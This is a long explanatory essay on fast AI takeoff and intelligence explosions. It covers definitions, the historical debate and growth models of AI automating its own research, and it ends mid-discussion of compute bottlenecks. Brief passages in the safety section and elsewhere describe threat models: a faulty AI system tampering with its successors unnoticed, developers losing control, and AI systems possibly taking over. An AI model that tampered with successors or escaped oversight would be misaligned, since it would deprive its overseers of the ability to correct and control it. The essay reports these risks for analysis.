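# Fast takeoff in AI, and whether limiting compute and techniques would make it less likely

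## What a fast takeoff is

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human-level ability at research to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, AI makes progress in months or less that would have taken years at the earlier pace. For decades, mostly futurists and a few bloggers discussed the idea. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged governments to prepare for something like it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic.

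Two terms related to fast takeoff are recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. This process can continue without speeding up if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI's own contribution to AI research. "Fast takeoff" describes only the pace of progress, so it could also happen without this feedback loop, for example if somebody found a much better use for existing chips and models. Everyday usage blurs this distinction. The introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) uses "fast takeoff" and "FOOM", an older slang word for the same thing, for what many people expect once AI gets good at improving itself. An intelligence explosion also doesn't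 require growth to become infinite in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes growth that is faster than exponential but never does so.

### Four questions in one

Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast may be answering different questions.

One is how soon it starts. Researchers call this "timelines", a word that covers several dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen, including the arrival of a system with some particular capability and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. None of these dates determines how long the takeoff lasts. Somebody could expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later. In practice, though, an early start and a fast takeoff tend to go together. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff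 speeds*, gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff lasting under a year, assuming that AI able to do all human cognitive work would need around 10³⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) to train with 2020 methods. With an assumption of 10³¹ FLOP, which also brings human-level AI closer, the chance rises to about 40%.

Continuous progress can still be fast, though people often hear "gradual" as "slow". *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is about as high as the point a millimetre away. Even without any jumps, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 15%. Someone can also expect very rapid change while rejecting both an intelligence explosion and a sudden jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about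 AI risk, attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

Definitions of takeoff also differ in whether they measure what AI can do or its effect on the world. Davidson calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. He guessed that if developers keep advanced AI under control, it might take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, and about ten years to go from being used in a fifth of economic tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers resist replacement, and people are wary of handing decisions to machines. These delays are shorter within AI research, where Davidson expected use to follow ability closely. If developers lose control, AI's impact could grow faster than its abilities, because AI systems would no longer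 depend on anyone's decision to deploy them.

### Three yardsticks

The best-known test of takeoff speed uses economic growth. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's growth forecast for 2026 as 3.1%, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve much faster growth than today's, and a fast one would have almost no precedent. The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long, and found them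 only before 3000 BC.

Davidson instead measures takeoff by AI's abilities, as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to when it could do 100%, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Assuming human-level AI by 2100, Davidson gave a probability of about 10% to a takeoff of under three months, 25% to under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten, but warned that these numbers were not robust. The estimates also depend on which tasks are counted. If takeoff is measured from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks, the probability that it takes under a year drops to about 10%. AI will probably take over research tasks before most others, so takeoff by this measure starts earlier.

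Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by the rate of progress, with advances that would otherwise take years happening in months or less. In their example, progress speeds up tenfold, so a year's worth takes about five weeks. This is the most direct of the three measures but also the least precise. They acknowledge in a note that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely, and researchers have no agreed unit for a year of AI progress.

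| Yardstick | What it tracks | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | World output | A one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it |
| Davidson, 2023 | Share of cognitive tasks AI could do | No fixed line; the central guess for 20% to 100% was three years |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Pace of AI progress | Years of advances in months or less |

The three do not cover the same period. Davidson's ends at about human level, where takeoff proper begins. Davidson guessed that getting from there to AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly everything would take less than a year.

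The same history can also meet one definition and fail another. Suppose AI's output adds to what humans produce and grows fivefold every year, while human output grows at 3.1% a year and AI research moves no faster at the end than at the start. By Chan and colleagues' measure there is no explosion, because AI research has not accelerated. By Christiano's test, however, this is a fast takeoff. For a long time AI is too small a part of the economy to notice, but once its output reaches about a third of human output, world output doubles in the following year, after growing by only about half over the previous four years.

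The model behind this example comes from the discussion under the online essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, where Christiano put the line between slow and fast takeoff at AI output tripling each year. Christiano thought AI output was growing faster than that at the time, but gave reasons to expect slower growth eventually, such as that humans and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. Christiano's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff rose from 30% to 40–50%. Christiano also thought it fairly likely that some measures of output would show a fast takeoff while others plausibly showed a slow one.

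### Where the idea comes from

The argument for a fast takeoff is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Some later quotations drop that proviso, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps it. Good also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, which doesn't refute the argument, but the argument also doesn't establish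 how long each round of redesign would take.

In a 2008 debate with Hanson, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that going from human-like AI to superintelligence might take anything from a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected change over decades, on the model of the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives one reason for expecting a faster change. Chips improved steadily for decades, but at a pace set by human engineers. Minds running a million times faster would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if they still needed eighteen months to produce the next generation of hardware. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined takeoff speeds by duration. As AI Impacts summarises them, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a fast one minutes to days, and a moderate one months or years, which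 includes much of what people now call fast.

Christiano took up Hanson's side of the debate, but he expects a much faster takeoff than Hanson did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, summarizes his argument that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would still change a great deal. Chess engines, ships and computers all improved fairly smoothly.

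In the exchange Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, Yudkowsky disputes the second half of that claim, arguing that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have far less than 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, the pile was almost critical but useless as a source of power. A chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, and grows if it sets off slightly more than one. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, partly because regulation would keep useful early systems out of the economy.

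Much of the dispute was about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Human brains are a modest modification of ape brains, yet only humans build reactors. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimps for science or technology, so it could miss an easy improvement, whereas AI companies look for exactly such improvements. Yudkowsky replied that a few genetic changes still opened up a huge range of abilities at once, so the space of possible designs contains steps like that, whoever is searching it. Christiano's point is a reason to expect fewer jumps from a deliberate search. How many fewer depends on how promptly developers find the easy improvements, which is an empirical question.

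Events since then have partly supported both views. Useful precursors did come first, as Christiano predicted. Chan and colleagues report that by May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. But world economic growth has stayed near 3%, as Yudkowsky predicted. So if world output doubled within a single year starting in 2027 or 2028, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast by Christiano's own test, because so little time remains for a four-year doubling to come first. Christiano's expectations have also changed. According to Mowshowitz, in November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

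### Why speed matters for safety

In a slow takeoff, developers can test systems a little below human level and fix what goes wrong, and governments have time to see what is happening. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that in a fast takeoff, developers have to work out safety methods in advance, without trial and error.

In the tenfold case, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. A model that took three months to evaluate for safety would be the equivalent of two and a half years out of date when the evaluation finished, and a company that released a model every quarter would make that large a jump with each release. A three-month lead over rival developers, which is modest today, might be decisive. Chan and colleagues worry about states in particular, since a country that sees a rival about to pull away has a motive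 to threaten or attack first.

They add two dangers that the arithmetic leaves out. Defences often depend on physical work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up the threat. For example, a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one person at a time. And as humans stop doing AI research, they lose the chance and the expertise to notice faults, including a faulty AI system tampering with its successors.

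Chan and colleagues allow that AI could also speed up safety research, and that attack and defence might accelerate together in cybersecurity. A slow takeoff has problems too, with many companies and governments competing and nobody in charge. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that in a fast takeoff one sensible developer could do everything right without having to persuade anyone. However, that developer would have to get it right the first time.

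### The building blocks

Developers make more capable AI from four capability building blocks. Compute is computing hardware and the operations it performs. Techniques are the algorithms and know-how for training and running AI. Trained models are building blocks too, because a developer can copy them, run many copies at once and build on them, and anyone can do the same with an open-weight model. Data includes text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and, increasingly, a model's own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check.

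The blocks are far more useful in combination. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of training compute and fairly small ones when there is little. A model with expert-level research ability would not achieve much on a single chip, but if it cost about as much to run as today's systems, it could do the work of at least several million top researchers on the compute that one leading developer already has.

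Chan and colleagues propose limiting the pace of progress directly, for instance by capping how far capabilities may rise in a given period. A different proposal is to reduce the building blocks available for a sudden jump, chiefly by limiting compute (chips and large training runs), the spread of training techniques, and access to trained models.

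## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

AI could produce new techniques faster than it could produce more of the other three building blocks. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether AI that does AI research could keep accelerating progress without any additional chips. A feedback loop through hardware is slow because chip factories take years to build. A software loop is faster because a company can use an improved model for its own AI research almost as soon as the model exists.

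### One turn of the loop

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run millions of AI researchers if its AI could do everything its human researchers do. They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one test, models produced about 500,000 tokens each while working on AI research tasks for up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, but even the low end, about 2 million, is far more than the few thousand people that leading companies employ.

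These AI researchers look for techniques that raise software efficiency, such as a better network design, cleaner training data, code that wastes less of each chip's capacity, or better software that lets the model use tools. Eth and Davidson give an example from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, the compute needed to run the best systems at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the efficiency of AI researchers doubles, a company running 20 million of them could run 40 million on the same chips, or use the savings to train a more capable model. Either way, more or better AI researchers then look for the next improvement.

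*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that improvements to AI also get harder to find, so AI that does AI research may not set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. If doubling the AI workforce a second time takes three times as much work as the first, the doubled workforce will take longer to do it. An explosion therefore depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

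### The growth model

The usual way to answer this uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6, because some of them do the same work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed workforce would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year, but with β above zero that percentage shrinks as A rises.

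When people do the research, L grows slowly and β usually wins, so a steady pace requires more and more researchers. Once AI does all of it, research labour equals compute (C) multiplied by software efficiency, or L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Higher efficiency (A) now makes the next idea harder to find but also enlarges the workforce looking for it. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. As A increases, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

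The ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency, and with it the size of the AI workforce, by about 2.8. The workforce only had to double to keep up the pace, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.7, and progress slows down.

Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values aren't interchangeable. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the usual r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2.

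To see how much r matters, suppose λ = 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Months taken by | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 3rd doubling | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 4th doubling | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 | 15.3 |
| All ten | 35 | 100 |

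Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. This takes just under three years if ideas run out slowly and more than eight if they run out faster. Even the slower case is a lot of progress with no new chips, although it is often described as the loop "fizzling out".

The example treats C as constant and assumes that research needs only labour. In practice, researchers also need compute for experiments, and a shortage of compute might slow the loop however many researchers there are.

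### Estimates of r

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so estimates of r come from research done by humans. If efficiency and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates, r is roughly the first growth rate divided by the second. For example, if efficiency quadruples while the number of researchers doubles, r is 2. Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort.

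Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for three subfields of AI, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these alongside other estimates, including a 2024 one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Field or data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
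| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and the highest is for language models, the most relevant field. But most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. In Ho and Whitfill's remaining subfield, the range is 0.38 to 2.71.

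The data are also too weak to justify the decimal places in these estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they defined the field too narrowly, they missed people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, and if too broadly, they counted people who contributed nothing. Either error biases r, upward or downward, if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed. The estimates also measure output by the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two.

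The most serious problem is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Since techniques such as the transformer help mostly at large scale, some of the gains that these estimates attribute to researchers may have needed the extra chips. Chan and colleagues think r would be lower if compute stayed constant, which is the situation the model is meant to describe. They also give reasons the true value could be higher. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and more capable researchers may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Ho and Whitfill concluded that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and called for experiments.

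Even a reliable value of r wouldn't be enough to determine how fast the loop accelerates, because that depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Averaging across Ho and Whitfill's three subfields, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. That makes r about 1.4, slightly lower than in the faster of the two examples above, but each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, compared with 87% in that example. If progress starts at one doubling every 4.5 months, it becomes ten times faster within about 17 months.

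However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with what λ is supposed to represent. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. With that cap and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The equation also may not hold at such speeds, since economists have only checked it against growth of a few per cent a year.

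### How much progress could fit into a year

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used this model to make a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their estimates for compressing the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, with growing compute and better software each contributing half. Since the simulation keeps compute fixed, three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvements.

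The forecast starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900, but research speeds up by less because the AI systems get in each other's way and share compute for experiments. Five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. For the speed-up in software progress, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. For r they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting the historical estimates for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter.

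The initial jump in speed matters more than you would expect from the argument over r. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years of software progress, which is equivalent to four years of AI progress overall. So the loop can pass the three-year mark without accelerating, as long as it doesn't slow down too soon. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one is much harder, because progress has to keep accelerating and there has to be enough room for improvement.

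How much more efficient AI software could become is mostly a guess. Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit. Each order of magnitude is a tenfold gain, equivalent to about a year of recent progress. About four of these would make AI training as efficient as human learning. The rest would require surpassing human learning, for example with better data and better learning algorithms. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit, so progress eventually slows even if it accelerates at first.

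Davidson and Houlden describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They do stand by a rougher estimate that, averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works. The calculation assumes constant compute, which probably makes these numbers too low. It also assumes that nobody pauses to understand a new model, test its safety or take legal advice, which has the opposite effect.

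### Why the time per generation matters

When r is above 1, efficiency in the growth model becomes infinite after a finite time. In the example with β = 0.4, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 46 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, without crossing it. Mathematicians call this behaviour a singularity.

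Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real asymptote, since some physical limit would presumably intervene. In August 2026, Ord showed that the mathematical case for the asymptote is also fragile, because it depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement happens in rounds. A company trains a model, the model helps design its successor, and the company then trains the successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

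If each generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, and four finite improvements can't produce an infinite one, however large they are. Suppose the first generation doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. Efficiency then rises about a thousandfold in the first year and about 67-million-fold in the second. This growth is faster than exponential, because the percentage gain keeps increasing. In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote, but no growth does if generations have a minimum length.

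Progress has a vertical asymptote only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If generations take one month, then half a month, a third, a quarter, and so on, their total length still grows without limit, so the generation time is falling too slowly. If the first generation takes one month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take only two months. Progress would then pass any level before the two months are up, even if each generation added only the same small amount.

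The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Computer speed would reach infinity after four years. The weak point is the assumption that every part of the work speeds up along with the thinking.

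Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times, meaning how long each round of self-improvement takes, can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but such gains probably run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way of training models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs currently last three months or more.

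Companies can shorten the wait by continuing to improve a model after its main training run or, as Eth and Davidson suggest, by using some of the efficiency gains to make training runs shorter instead of making models better. Forethought ran a version of its simulation in which part of the software progress goes into faster training, and its broad conclusions still held. It is unclear how far either approach can go, but neither needs to bring the time between model generations close to zero to produce several years of progress in one year.

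Ord therefore describes an intelligence explosion with several phases. Growth speeds up while AI replaces work that used to run at human speed, settles at a much faster exponential rate once the time between AI generations stops falling, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. Ord stresses that this shouldn't reassure us, because a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers even if the pace never rose again.

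Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but given this result, it wouldn't show that an asymptote lay ahead. Whether there is one depends on later growth, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly each round of self-improvement could happen.

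### More researchers or better ones

In the growth model, A measures efficiency, so strictly speaking the model describes a rapidly growing population of AI researchers who are no cleverer than the first. Ord says "labour explosion" would be a better name for this. The model gives something like a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably choose the mix of the two that worked best.

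Tadepalli objects to treating the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. If only the total amount of labour mattered, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model has two separate quantities instead. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of compute gets done. (Doing the same task better counts as efficiency here, which isn't how most people use the word.)

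For AI to keep speeding up its own progress, both its efficiency and its capability have to improve, and the slower of the two limits the pace. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but progress still has to wait for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same compute has to cover all of them and the number of AI systems doing research doesn't grow.

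Tadepalli then estimated the rates of return for both efficiency and capability from recent data. Again, each has to exceed 1. The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, just above 1. For capability, Tadepalli used the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every 131 days between 2023 and 2025, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to humans. Subtracting the contribution of growing compute leaves a return of 3.45.

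In 200,000 simulations that varied these inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49%. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The figure also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of it could stop the loop even when both returns exceed 1. The 60% comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks, which may not closely resemble the work of an AI company.

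The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Companies could supply much of the data needed to estimate that rate.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already useful enough to keep the loop accelerating with no additional people or compute. They break the loop into three links: research effort raises efficiency, efficiency raises capability, and capability raises research effort. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three links' strengths is above 1.

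Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Research effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the first link has a strength of about 1. Given the data on the second link, the loop requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

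The actual figure seems to have been lower than 15%. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made software engineers more productive. By spring 2026 the best models had gained about 16 points, and engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower still.

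The 9% figure is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the figure for the end of that period could be higher. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been about 17% per point, which is over the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It would be only about 8% with a return to research of 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, although that estimate counts researchers and not the compute they use. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

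### Would better AI research lead to general ability?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that fully automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else.

Reed's central claim is that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusually easy to practise, because the text programmers write is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the work. Learning to negotiate from such material is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Techniques for learning more from each example don't solve this, because there are hardly any examples.

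Reed has two objections to having an isolated AI practise on artificial problems. The first is that AIs doing research inside a closed data centre could not tell whether doing well on an artificial problem meant doing well on the real one. Test scores can already mislead in programming, where the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. The second objection, which Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows which product customers will prefer until they have the chance to buy it. An isolated AI would therefore raise its test scores without becoming much more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. General ability would have to come from using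 AI throughout the economy, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide.

One reply is that people don't practise everything in advance either, but learn on the job. If automated researchers invented AI that could do the same, it could start a job knowing little and learn quickly. Reed doubts that they could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Cunningham and colleagues, who also expect narrow progress to come first, think it could happen by accident if a system optimising only for higher test scores discovered how to learn from very few examples while in use. A company could also test a learning method on kinds of problem it had held back. It is unclear whether the problems available to the company are varied enough for this, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

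A reader of Reed's essay also argued that the ability to generalise can arrive suddenly after long training, so its absence today may be a poor guide to later systems. The reader added that the isolated data centre is unrealistic, because companies will keep deploying AI in the industries where that is easiest. This second point weakens Reed's conclusion less than it might seem to, since AI would still learn at its customers' pace.

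The more mathematical work also supports Reed's view. Ord observes that even unlimited efficiency might not help in fields without a clean way to score answers, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chan and colleagues expect that in biology, for instance, AI might have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

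But Reed's objection doesn't rule out the loop itself. AI research is one of the fields where results are quick to check, and Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop needs only the narrow abilities that contribute to it. Those could accelerate while the abilities that matter to most of the economy lag behind. Superhuman ability would then most likely appear first in mathematics and software, including breaking into computers, where an attack either works or doesn't. An explosion confined to such tasks would fall far short of the general superintelligence that Good imagined, but it could still be dangerous.

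## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

AI companies use a great deal of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new technique will improve a model, so they have to train a model with it and measure the result. A company that automated its research could therefore end up with millions of AI researchers and too few chips to test their ideas.

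The simplest growth model leaves this out. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency was quicker than the last because the AI workforce kept growing. Suppose instead that the number of experiments limits progress and the company gets no more chips. Research effort then stays constant however large the workforce becomes, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^0.4, or about 1.32, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 7.9 and the third 10.4. Ten doublings take over 23 years instead of just under three.

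### What σ measures

Which of these cases is closer to the truth depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

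F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. F replaces L in the growth model. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and the formula becomes a weighted sum, so enough extra labour makes up for any shortage of compute. If research needs them in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and the scarcer input alone limits research effort, so extra labour doesn't help when compute is the scarcer input.

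If σ is above 1, frozen compute eventually stops mattering, and the loop accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, as before. If σ is below 1, frozen compute limits research effort however much labour is added. Lasting acceleration then requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, research effort has no upper limit, but labour counts only in proportion to its weight, and the condition becomes (1−γ)λ > β. The example fails this test when labour and compute have equal weights, since half of 0.6 is less than 0.4.

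| Months taken by | Labour is the only input | σ = 1, equal weights | Compute sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 3rd doubling | 4.5 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 4th doubling | 4.0 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 | 11.2 | 72.8 |
| All ten | 35 | 84 | 282 |

A value of σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but the maximum speed may be very high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated how much faster than today software could improve if AI labour became unlimited while compute stayed fixed. His figures also give labour and compute equal weight.

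| σ | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Sceptics have pointed to US manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as it is today, and it would then slow down as ideas got harder to find. If σ were slightly higher, at 0.83, the ceiling would be well above the tenfold speed-up that worries Chan and colleagues.

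### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the cost of renting chips and the amount of compute used. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so they could check how far the companies shifted from people to chips. If compute per employee rose by a larger percentage than the ratio of wages to compute prices, σ is above 1.

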